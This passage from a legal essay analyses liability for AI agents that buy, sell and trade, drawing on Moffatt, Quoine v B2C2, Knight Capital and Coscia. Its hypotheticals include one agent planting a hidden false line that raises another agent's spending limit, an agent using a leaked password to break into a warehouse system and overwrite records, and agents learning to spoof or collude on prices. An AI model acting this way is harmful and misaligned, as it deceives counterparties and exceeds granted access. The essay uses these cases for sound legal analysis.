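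Suppose the retailer had told Seller A in writing beforehand that its agent could order no more than $5,000 of goods at a time. Seller A could not then reasonably believe that the agent had authority to place a $60,000 order. On the tool theory, the retailer would argue that Seller A could not reasonably have taken the payment as consent, or that Seller A had reason to know of a mistake. American law often lets a mistaken party cancel in that situation, unless it bore the risk of the mistake. Seller A might say that the retailer took that risk when it entrusted the limit to a prompt, but this is a weak answer from a seller that saw the error and profited from it. The case is harder if the buying agent mentioned the limit only to the selling agent and no human at Seller A read the message. The algorithmic trading cases deal with whose knowledge counts.

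In the next variation, Seller A's agent hides a line in its product description that says an administrator has raised the buying agent's limit to $100,000. The resulting order is not a forgery, because it came from the retailer's own system. But a party can generally cancel a contract that the other side obtained through a false statement, if the statement was fraudulent or important enough to affect the decision. On the tool theory, Seller A should not be able to argue that it deceived no one because no human at the retailer read the line. If the buying agent's acceptance counts as the retailer's, the false statement that produced it should count as having misled the retailer.

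Seller A also could not easily disown the trick by claiming that no one had told its agent to use it. Article 7 of the model law attributes even unexpected outputs to the person who used the system. Proving fraud may require evidence of what someone at Seller A knew or intended, but an American court can let the buyer cancel the contract over an innocent misrepresentation if it was important. But a selling agent would do nothing wrong by applying ordinary sales pressure, such as saying truthfully that only 600 chairs were left and that the price would rise the next day.

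Consumers have some protection when they make a mistake with a seller's program. Suppose someone means to order six chairs from a shop's AI agent, types 600, and the agent accepts at once. Under section 10 of the Uniform Act, the buyer can cancel if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must tell the seller promptly, follow the seller's reasonable instructions for returning or destroying anything received, and not have benefited from it. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms. If the seller shows a confirmation screen, however, the ordinary law of mistake applies instead.

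Section 10 gives much less help to a consumer whose own AI agent orders 600 chairs by mistake. The special right covers errors by an individual. The drafters classed an electronic agent's error as a system error, which falls under the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. A confirmation screen might not protect the consumer either, because the agent could click through it in less than a second. Article 14 of the UN convention has a similar rule for typing errors, which would help an employee who mistyped a business order, but the convention excludes consumer purchases. Other consumer laws may give some protection. In the European Union, for example, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

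### What tribunals and courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told him that a passenger could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the lower fare, but Air Canada refused.

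Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

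The decision supports attributing a program's words to the company that uses it, but it does not show that a chatbot's promise is a contract. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that depends on whether the company took reasonable care to be accurate. Rivers did not decide whether the chatbot had changed the ticket's terms. Other courts also do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal. Even so, Air Canada's argument has not become a general defence. Courts, regulators and insurers have been making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

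A US federal appeals court has since held that the person who directs an AI agent to enter a password-protected site is responsible for the access, as reported in PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). That fits the tool theory and would help Seller A argue that the chair order was the retailer's act, not the developer's. But the case was about access to a website, not a contract. A court could accept that the agent acted for the retailer and still rule that the retailer did not have to honour an order above its limit.

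### What a disclaimer can shift

Companies that supply AI agents often state in their terms that the software makes mistakes and that the customer is responsible for what it does. Such terms can shift a loss between the supplier and the retailer, who agreed to them, but they cannot take away Seller A's rights without its agreement. If the order binds the retailer, the retailer cannot use those terms to refuse to pay Seller A.

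The retailer may instead want to recover its loss from the agent's supplier, whose terms may limit the claim. Suppose the retailer pays $200 a month for the buying agent, and the supplier's terms cap liability at a year's fees. If the retailer must pay $60,000 for chairs that it can resell for only $35,000, it loses $25,000 but can recover at most $2,400. The model law does not affect such a claim, which depends on the contract and on other national law. Courts may refuse to enforce a cap that is unfair to a consumer or that covers the supplier's own fraud.

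The retailer can also use a disclaimer of its own, telling sellers before any negotiation that an order above $5,000 has no effect until a named employee confirms it. This would work on either theory, because a seller who had received the notice could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to place a larger order, or that the agent's payment alone was an acceptance. The notice has to arrive before the deal, and the retailer has to follow it. If the retailer regularly paid for larger orders without confirming them, sellers could reasonably disregard the notice.

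Similarly, a seller's disclaimer could prevent its agent's proposal from being an offer. Seller A might state, for example, that its selling agent can only provide information and that an employee must approve every sale. A vague warning that AI can make mistakes would protect Seller A less, especially if it took the deposit and prepared the chairs for delivery. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms because the airline never provided the relevant part of them. The decision leaves open whether clearer terms, if put in evidence, could have protected the airline.

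Marketplace rules can reach further because both the buyer and the seller accept them. They could make each business responsible for everything its agent sends, which would be effective under article 7 of the model law, and remove the exception for unexpected actions, as article 8 allows. They could also require human confirmation above a certain price or the reversal of obvious errors. A business that joins a marketplace may therefore settle how far its agent can bind it before the agent sends any messages. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for dealings between businesses, prepared with UNCITRAL's collaboration, though the European Law Institute had not adopted the May 2026 version.

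## What algorithmic trading law says about deals between programs

Programs have traded with each other on financial markets for decades, so judges and regulators have already handled trades that no human saw until afterwards. The most useful contract case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The price was so strange that any human trader would have stopped to check it, and the judges had to decide what a company knows when only its software took part in the deal.

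### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers swapped cryptocurrencies. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that customers could find someone to trade with. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that it did about 98 percent of the market-making there. Its Quoter program collected prices from other exchanges and placed orders based on them.

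On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some login passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to Quoter. Quoter could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. Customers gradually used up the existing orders, and by 19 April few remained.

Two customers, the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually checked whether they could repay it, using the available orders to estimate what it would cost to buy the ether back. With so few orders left, that estimate rose sharply, and the software treated both customers as unable to repay. It then bought ether for them at the best available price, without contacting them first.

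That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had designed its software almost single-handedly. The software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run on an empty list, so Boonen had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. Thirteen trades went through at 10 bitcoin or a tiny fraction less, and B2C2 received just over 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

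Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them. Under its terms of use, filled orders were irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website, which warned that the exchange might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice to make that warning part of the contract.

### Whose knowledge counted

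Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side did not know but should have, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were taking place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine, and at what time.

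Quoine asked the judges to imagine that the traders had met face to face on a trading floor. Four of the five judges rejected this as artificial, because the traders had chosen to let programs deal for them and had not bargained for a final chance to review each trade. The majority instead examined what Boonen, the programmer of B2C2's software, knew. The software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour could be traced to his decisions.

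The majority's test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept an offer at the fallback price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The Court of Appeal extended the period to when the contract was made, since a programmer or operator might learn of a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it.

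On the evidence, Boonen had done neither. He first set a very high fallback price, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew the list of orders might become empty but thought trades at the fallback price were unlikely, and he learned of Quoter's failure only after the trades. The majority also held that the customers had made no mistake about the price, because the exchange's software had bought at the best price on offer, as designed. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was not a term of their contracts with B2C2. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim.

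Lord Mance dissented and would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades. He relied on an email that Boonen sent at 6.15 the next morning, reporting a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He thought it showed that a trader who saw the trades would recognise a fundamental error at once. The majority thought the email came too late to show what Boonen knew before the trades, and that someone who had set a trap would hardly have reported it.

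He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a serious error. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have made the remedy discretionary, so that a court could refuse it if someone else had bought the bitcoin in good faith. Carelessness by Quoine would not have ruled out the remedy, since a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same trades.

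The majority's approach lets traders rely on completed deals, which matters when they resell within minutes. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But it also lets a company keep a windfall from an error that its staff recognise as soon as they see it. Lord Mance's test seems fairer where the price is absurd and the parties can still undo the deal.

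### An agent that sets its own price

Suppose the retailer's buying agent loses access to its price lists, as Quoter did. Seller A has told its selling agent only to get the best price it can, and the agent asks for $25,000 a chair, 250 times the usual price. The buying agent accepts, and the order comes to $15 million. Nobody at Seller A chose the price or knew about the missing price lists, and the model's developer had never considered chair sales.

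A defence of mistake would probably fail under the majority's test, because no human on the seller's side knew of the mistake or planned to exploit it. That would give companies a reason to foresee as little as possible and to avoid monitoring their agents.

But a court would not have to apply the test to AI agents. The majority tied it to deterministic programs and stressed that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses to changing conditions. AI agents can, and they may quote different prices in response to the same prompt. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

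A court could focus on the deployer, since the majority already counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program. If a manager at Seller A saw the $25,000 price, realised that the buyer's system had failed and let the negotiation continue, the retailer could cancel. A court could also read the selling agent's log. If the agent had written that the buyer seemed to have lost its price data and that it should close the deal quickly, the court could attribute that information to Seller A, just as it attributes the agent's offers. However, a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its choice. A 2026 Delaware draft bill would instead create presumptions about what an AI agent knows and intends.

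Lord Mance's test is easier to apply because no one has to work out what the model or its programmer knew. Any furniture dealer would see that $25,000 for an ordinary shop chair was an error. But the test would not release the retailer from its original order, because that order was at a normal price.

The original order raises a different problem if the buying agent told the selling agent about its $5,000 limit but no human at Seller A read the message. If only human knowledge counts, Seller A did not know about the limit. But in *Quoine*, nobody had communicated the mistake, whereas here the limit was sent to the system that Seller A had set up to negotiate, and that system received it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a business can receive an electronic message even if no individual is aware of it. The retailer would have a good argument that a seller that takes orders through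 software cannot ignore what buyers tell that software.

### Making firms control their programs in advance

Financial regulators require trading firms to control their programs, whether or not anyone foresaw a particular failure, rather than relying only on lawsuits after a loss.

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule for broker-dealers (firms licensed to trade for customers or for themselves) with direct access to an exchange. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, these firms must have controls for erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit and capital limits. A broker that lets a customer's program trade through its connection must apply the controls to that program's orders too. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply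 with the rule.

Knight Capital, a large American broker-dealer, lacked adequate controls to contain a defect in its order-routing software. On 1 August 2012, certain orders triggered the defect, and the software could no longer detect when orders had been filled, according to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The software kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes it sent four million while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013).

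Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute. Advisor.ca reported that before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The SEC argued that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed the ones it had. The SEC did not have to show that a programmer intended or expected four million orders, the kind of inquiry that decided *Quoine*. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which Knight bore itself. Knight survived because investors put in $400 million within a week.

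The European Union regulates the same risks in more detail. Its main law on financial markets, known as MiFID II, sets general duties for firms that use trading algorithms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) specifies them. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, lists the headings, which range from testing to order records. In practice, a firm must:

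- test its programs away from the live market and introduce them in a controlled way
- set limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they reach an exchange
- monitor trading in real time
- be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once, using what traders call a kill switch
- assess its systems every year, with senior managers approving the resulting report.

Firms that trade at very high speed must also keep detailed records of their orders, so that a regulator can reconstruct what a program did.

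Such order limits protect a trading firm the way a spending cap in the wallet would have protected the retailer. A kill switch would probably have come too late for the chair order, because it cancels unaccepted orders but does not undo a completed deal.

### Finding intent in a program's design

Some offences do require proof of intent. One is spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Suppose a trader wants to buy ten contracts cheaply. The trader's program places an order to buy ten and several large orders to sell. Other traders think many people are selling, so they lower their prices. The program then buys the ten contracts and cancels the large orders.

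Michael Coscia, an American commodities trader, commissioned a program that worked this way. Its designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted something that would act "like a decoy", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). Coscia received a 36-month prison sentence, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, as Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) reports.

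The court also treated the design of Coscia's program as evidence of intent, according to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*. Traders may lawfully cancel an order when circumstances change, but Coscia's program cancelled its large orders when they were in danger of being filled, which suggested that he never wanted them filled. The trading figures supported this inference. LexBlog reports that only 0.08 percent of his large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were filled, and that he accounted for 96 percent of all cancellations of Brent oil futures on another exchange.

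An AI agent might learn to spoof without anyone asking for a decoy. If its deployer told it only to make money, and it learned by trial and error that placing and cancelling large orders moved the price, prosecutors would have the trading figures but no witness like Park. The prompt would then be important evidence. An instruction to "create some selling pressure before you buy" would look much like Coscia's request, whereas "trade profitably within the law" would suggest that the deployer did not intend the spoofing. The deployer would be in a worse position if it saw the pattern and left the agent running.

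EU law depends less on intent. Under its Market Abuse Regulation, orders that send misleading signals about supply or demand can count as manipulation even if nobody meant to mislead. Trading firms must also run automated checks for manipulation by their own systems. A firm could therefore face a regulatory penalty for an agent's spoofing even if prosecutors could not prove a crime against any individual.

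### Exploiting another trader's bot

In the prosecution of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, the alleged victims' own trading bots had made the losing trades. On the Ethereum blockchain, transactions wait in a public queue before they become final, and bots compete to profit from them. Prosecutors said that in April 2023 the brothers took $25 million in 12 seconds by luring such bots with bait transactions and exploiting a flaw in MEV-Boost, software used by most of the validators who check new transactions.

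In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the charges against the brothers because it needed more facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025). That November, the jury failed to agree on a verdict after a three-week trial. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

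Clarke ruled that prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. She added that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against their conduct. She did not decide whether the conduct was moral or broke other laws. Prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks. However, other judges do not have to follow Clarke's reasoning, and the ruling does not prevent the bots' owners from bringing civil claims.

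The ruling does not make it lawful to deceive an AI agent. If Seller A tricks the buying agent with a false statement about the agent's spending limit, prosecutors can cite that statement as a misrepresentation. They would have a harder case if Seller A said nothing false but found a bug that made the retailer's wallet pay the deposit twice. The retailer could still sue to recover the second payment, since it owed only one.

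### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Two sellers' programs can also harm a buyer without making any deal with each other. If two furniture sellers agree to charge $110 a chair instead of $100, the retailer overpays by $6,000 for 600 chairs, and both sellers have broken competition law. Using software to carry out the agreement is no defence. In 2015, an American who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace pleaded guilty to price-fixing after he and his competitors agreed to coordinate prices through algorithms.

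The difficulty arises when there is no such agreement. Each seller might tell its program only to maximise profit, and each program might learn that if it cuts its price, the other will too, so both keep their prices high. In a simulation published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues found that simple learning programs did this consistently without communicating. If one program undercut the other, the other cut its price too for a while, and then both gradually returned to the higher level. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models also reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their prompts affected those prices.

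The main US ban on price-fixing requires an agreement, and companies do not break it merely by watching and matching each other's prices. EU law also covers looser coordination, but it still requires more than intelligent adaptation to a competitor's behaviour. If programs independently learn to keep prices high, those prices may therefore be lawful in both places, even though buyers pay as much as they would to a cartel. A legislature could close this gap by restricting certain pricing methods or by requiring firms to test whether their programs keep prices above the competitive level.

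Price fixing may be easier to prosecute when AI agents can exchange messages than when programs only observe prices. If one selling agent proposes keeping chairs at $110 and the other accepts, the log contains what looks like an agreement. A seller that wants its agent's messages to count as its own when they win a sale would struggle to disown them when they fix a price. The European Commission's guidelines similarly treat pricing algorithms as remaining under the control of the firm that uses them. Criminal liability would be harder to establish if no human knew about the exchange.

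### What carries over to ordinary commerce

Businesses can adopt some of the safeguards without a financial regulator. Besides capping orders, the retailer can test its agent on simulated sellers and have an employee watch large purchases. A marketplace can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices, as many stock exchanges do, if it makes that rule part of its contract with users, which Quoine failed to do.

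Pricing errors are harder to spot outside financial markets. Ether had a public price, so nobody doubted that 10 bitcoin was far too much. A custom chair may have no market price, and a high price could reflect better wood or faster delivery. Lord Mance's test would then settle only extreme cases.

The larger difference is who may trade. Trading firms hold licences and must meet capital requirements, and the exchange knows who they are. Even on Quoine's exchange, where customers dealt anonymously, a user number could be used to identify the parties to a completed trade. In many financial markets, a clearing house also stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if one of them cannot pay. A retailer buying chairs normally has no such protection. Seller B could promise to follow every rule on testing and limits and still be unable to repay the deposit if its controls failed. Seller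 C has no known operator to license or fine. Marketplaces and payment firms could check sellers the way brokers check orders, but an agent with its own stablecoin wallet can trade without them.

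## Who pays when agents cause harm

An AI agent can harm someone who never agreed to deal with it, and that person usually has to sue in tort.

Suppose the retailer's buying agent tries to check that the 600 chairs exist before ordering them. It finds a leaked password online, logs in to the stock system of the warehouse company that stores Seller A's furniture, and accidentally overwrites the delivery records. The warehouse company loses $100,000 restoring the records and compensating customers for late deliveries. It could claim against the retailer, the developer of the buying agent, or the supplier of the browsing tool that the agent used to log in.

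### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the warehouse company would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a loss of a kind that courts compensate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises that state's rule as making everyone responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person.

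A court would examine the companies' conduct, not the program's. The retailer may have been careless to give its agent unrestricted internet access. The developer may have failed to test whether the agent would use passwords it came across, and the tool supplier may have failed to block their use.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the retailer could pay $2,000 a year for a control that stops its agent from using any password the retailer did not supply. If there is a 5 percent chance each year of a $100,000 loss without the control, the expected loss is $5,000, and a reasonable retailer would buy the control. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is $1,000, and it is not careless to go without the control. Nobody knows these probabilities well for AI agents, but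 a company that has read reports of agents using stolen passwords can hardly treat the chance as zero.

Defendants are generally liable only for the kinds of harm they could have foreseen, though they need not have foreseen the exact events. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the law professor Andrew Selbst argued that AI makes even the general kind of harm difficult to foresee, because users often cannot predict or recognise a system's individual errors. The retailer could argue that it reasonably relied on the developer's tests, and the developer could argue that it could not anticipate every use. If a court accepted both arguments, the warehouse company would have suffered a loss through no one's carelessness.

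Negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. This limit matters for agents that trade because most of the harm they do is financial. If Seller B never delivers the chairs, the retailer probably cannot recover its deposit by suing the developer of Seller B's model for carelessness. Courts make an exception for careless statements in some relationships, which is how Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice.

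The warehouse company has a better claim if a court treats the overwritten records as damaged property, but courts disagree about whether data is property. Hacking statutes avoid that problem. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue if its losses, including the cost of restoring data, reach $5,000 within a year. But the Act requires intentional access, and no human at the retailer intended any.

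### Vicarious liability

An employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a human buyer had broken into the stock system to check on the chairs, the warehouse company could sue the buyer and probably the retailer. To hold the retailer liable, it would have to prove that the buyer committed a tort, that the buyer was an employee or something close to one, and that the tort was closely enough connected with the job.

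Nobody can be vicariously liable for a tort by an AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person and so cannot commit one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and technology experts that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took this position in a draft statement on AI harms that it issued for comment in early 2026. According to the draft, an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. The draft leaves most other claims to ordinary contract and negligence law, and it considers whether professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI as well as for using it badly. The taskforce's statements do not bind judges, but English courts relied on its 2019 statement when they first had to decide whether cryptocurrency was property.

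The legal scholar Anat Lior argued in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that courts should extend vicarious liability to AI by analogy. Otherwise, a business could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. The injured party would still have to show that the AI agent did something that would be a tort if a human had done it, but not that anyone at the business using the agent was careless.

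Courts would then have to decide what counts as the agent's job. Checking stock before an order seems to be part of a buyer's work, even when the buyer does it unlawfully. Whether the retailer should pay is less clear if a stranger's hidden text on a web page had redirected the agent to attack the warehouse. The retailer could also easily avoid the extension by hiring an outside purchasing firm to run the agent, if courts kept the rule that a business is not normally liable for the torts of independent contractors.

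### Defective products and dangerous activities

A product liability claim requires proof that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In the United States, the defect can lie in how the maker built or designed the product or in what warnings it gave. To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. The warehouse company might point to a browsing tool that accepts only passwords the user supplies.

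One bad decision by an AI agent does not prove a defect, because a well-designed model also makes mistakes and may handle the same task properly on another run. To show a defect, experts would have to run the agent many times and compare it with an alternative version. If the agent used leaked passwords in 40 of 10,000 test runs, and a version with one extra check did so in two, the warehouse company would have good evidence. The developer could reply that the tests did not resemble the retailer's use.

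American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot that a mother blamed for her son's suicide. The plaintiffs in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed that November over the suicide of a 23-year-old ChatGPT user, also rely on product liability (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). In June 2026 Florida's attorney general filed a ten-count complaint against OpenAI over ChatGPT, with claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Wins for these plaintiffs would only partly help the warehouse company, because product liability, like negligence, seldom covers purely financial loss.

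Strict liability for dangerous activities is simpler to prove, because someone who uses explosives, for example, has to pay for the resulting damage even if they took every precaution. American courts generally apply it only to activities that are not in common use and that carry a highly significant risk even when done with reasonable care. Ordering furniture through an AI agent meets neither condition. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems with dangerous, poorly understood capabilities as an activity subject to strict liability.

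Strict liability gives companies a reason to consider whether to run a risky system at all, as well as how carefully to run it. But if it applied to every AI agent, companies would have to pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Some might then keep using human buyers even when agents would make fewer mistakes. The case for strict liability is stronger when a company deliberately tests agents that can break into other people's computers, because outsiders bear the risk and can do little to reduce it.

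### What changes in Europe on 9 December

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software counts as a product.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges must consider the product's ability to learn after release and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A maker can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the software, for instance through updates.

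The directive also makes proof easier. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. These provisions suit cases involving AI agents, since usually only the developer, not the victim, has the test results.

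Yet the directive would not help the warehouse company, because only human beings can claim. It covers death, injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for business, and the loss of private data. A consumer whose shopping agent deleted the family's photographs could claim the cost of restoring them, but not the €2,000 the agent wasted on unwanted chairs, because that loss is purely financial. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

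The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped businesses bring fault-based claims. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, a court could in some cases have presumed the causal link. For an ordinary buying agent, which the EU does not class as high-risk, the court would first have had to find that the link was excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that autumn. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

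### Judging a program that has no intentions

Some wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. A seller commits fraud if it makes a statement knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true. If a human salesperson invents a stock figure, the buyer can ask what the salesperson knew, but if Seller A's agent invents one, perhaps nobody at Seller A knew.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so companies would escape liability for using them if the law required intent. They propose that courts use objective standards instead. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or compare its conduct with what reasonable care requires. They argue that the standard should be higher where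 a human in the same role would owe special loyalty to a client, as a trustee does.

The people and companies that design and deploy the program would be liable. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human with an AI program should not lower anyone's duty of care. In the invented-stock example, a court would ask whether a reasonable seller with the same information would have stated that figure. The buyer would not have to show that the model, or anyone at Seller A, meant to deceive. Ayres and Balkin's own main examples are defamation and copyright. In a defamation case, a court could ask whether a company took reasonable steps to reduce false statements about people. In a copyright case, it could ask about filters and other safeguards against copying.

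Some computer scientists think intention can be defined for AI systems after all. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Experts could rerun the warehouse incident with the stock figure already in the prompt. If the buying agent no longer used the leaked password, then by this definition it had originally used the password in order to get the figure. Mukherjee and Chang similarly suggest treating a system's goal-directed behaviour as a proxy for intent and its predictions as a proxy for foresight. But Ayres and Balkin's approach does not depend on programs lacking intentions, so a court could apply it without settling what intention means for a model, and the victim would not have to pay for the reruns.

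Objective standards work less well where intention separates lawful from unlawful conduct. Michael Coscia's cancelled orders, for example, were criminal only because he had never wanted them filled. If prosecutors had to show only that a program's cancellations would foreseeably mislead others, they could convict people for ordinary trading. A court should also distinguish a company that told its agent to lie from one whose agent lied despite reasonable safeguards, especially when deciding whether to award punitive damages. It can tell them apart by looking at the instructions people gave.

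Courts would also have to decide whom to compare an AI agent with when judging whether it acted reasonably. An agent can read a 300-page contract in seconds but may obey hidden text that no human would take seriously. A human standard would excuse it for missing a clause on page 280, and a standard based on typical AI agents might excuse it for obeying the hidden text. Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) argues that courts should at first judge machines against a reasonable person, then judge people against machines once machines become safer than people. For an agent that is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, courts would probably have to choose a standard for each task.

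The objective approach is persuasive for compensation because the victim's loss is the same whatever the program intended. But courts would still need another basis for dividing liability between the developer and the deployer.

### Harm from agents that each behave acceptably

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on genetics. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and planned to buy one from its rival if an order came in. Each round of updates multiplied the price by about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million in about 52 rounds. The actual listing peaked at $23,698,655.93.

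In 2011, two Amazon sellers used software that set each one's price for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, as a multiple of the other's, which drove the price above $23 million. Both rules were sensible on their own, and neither seller had chosen that price. Nobody bought the book at that price, but similar loops can cause real losses. Lewis Hammond and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that tests of single systems can miss failures that arise only when several interact.

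Suppose 400 retailers each have a buying agent, and every agent sends 25 stock queries to a warehouse company's server in the same minute. The server can handle 8,000 queries a minute, so it crashes when it receives 10,000. Twenty-five queries is a reasonable number, so none of the retailers has obviously been careless. Causation is also difficult to establish, because courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Without any one agent's queries, the server would still have received 9,975 and crashed.

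Courts have ways around the causation problem. Many American courts accept that several contributions can each be a cause if together they were enough to produce the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye. California's highest court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet was not his. But these solutions apply to defendants who did something wrong, and the 400 retailers could argue that they did not.

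The warehouse company would do better to look for someone who could have foreseen the combined effect. If most of the agents ran on one developer's software, and that software checked stock at exactly nine o'clock by default, the developer could have spread the queries out. A marketplace that had directed the agents to the server could have limited the traffic. The warehouse company might also bear some of the blame for not limiting traffic to its server. If no one could reasonably have foreseen the crash, the warehouse company bears the loss under negligence law. A legislature could change that result by making every deployer contribute to a compensation fund.

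### Dividing a loss of $100,000

The break-in at the warehouse company involved only one agent, but three companies may have contributed to it. Suppose a court finds that the retailer was 50 percent responsible, the developer 30 percent and the tool supplier 20 percent. The supplier is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Rule | Retailer pays | Developer pays | Supplier pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
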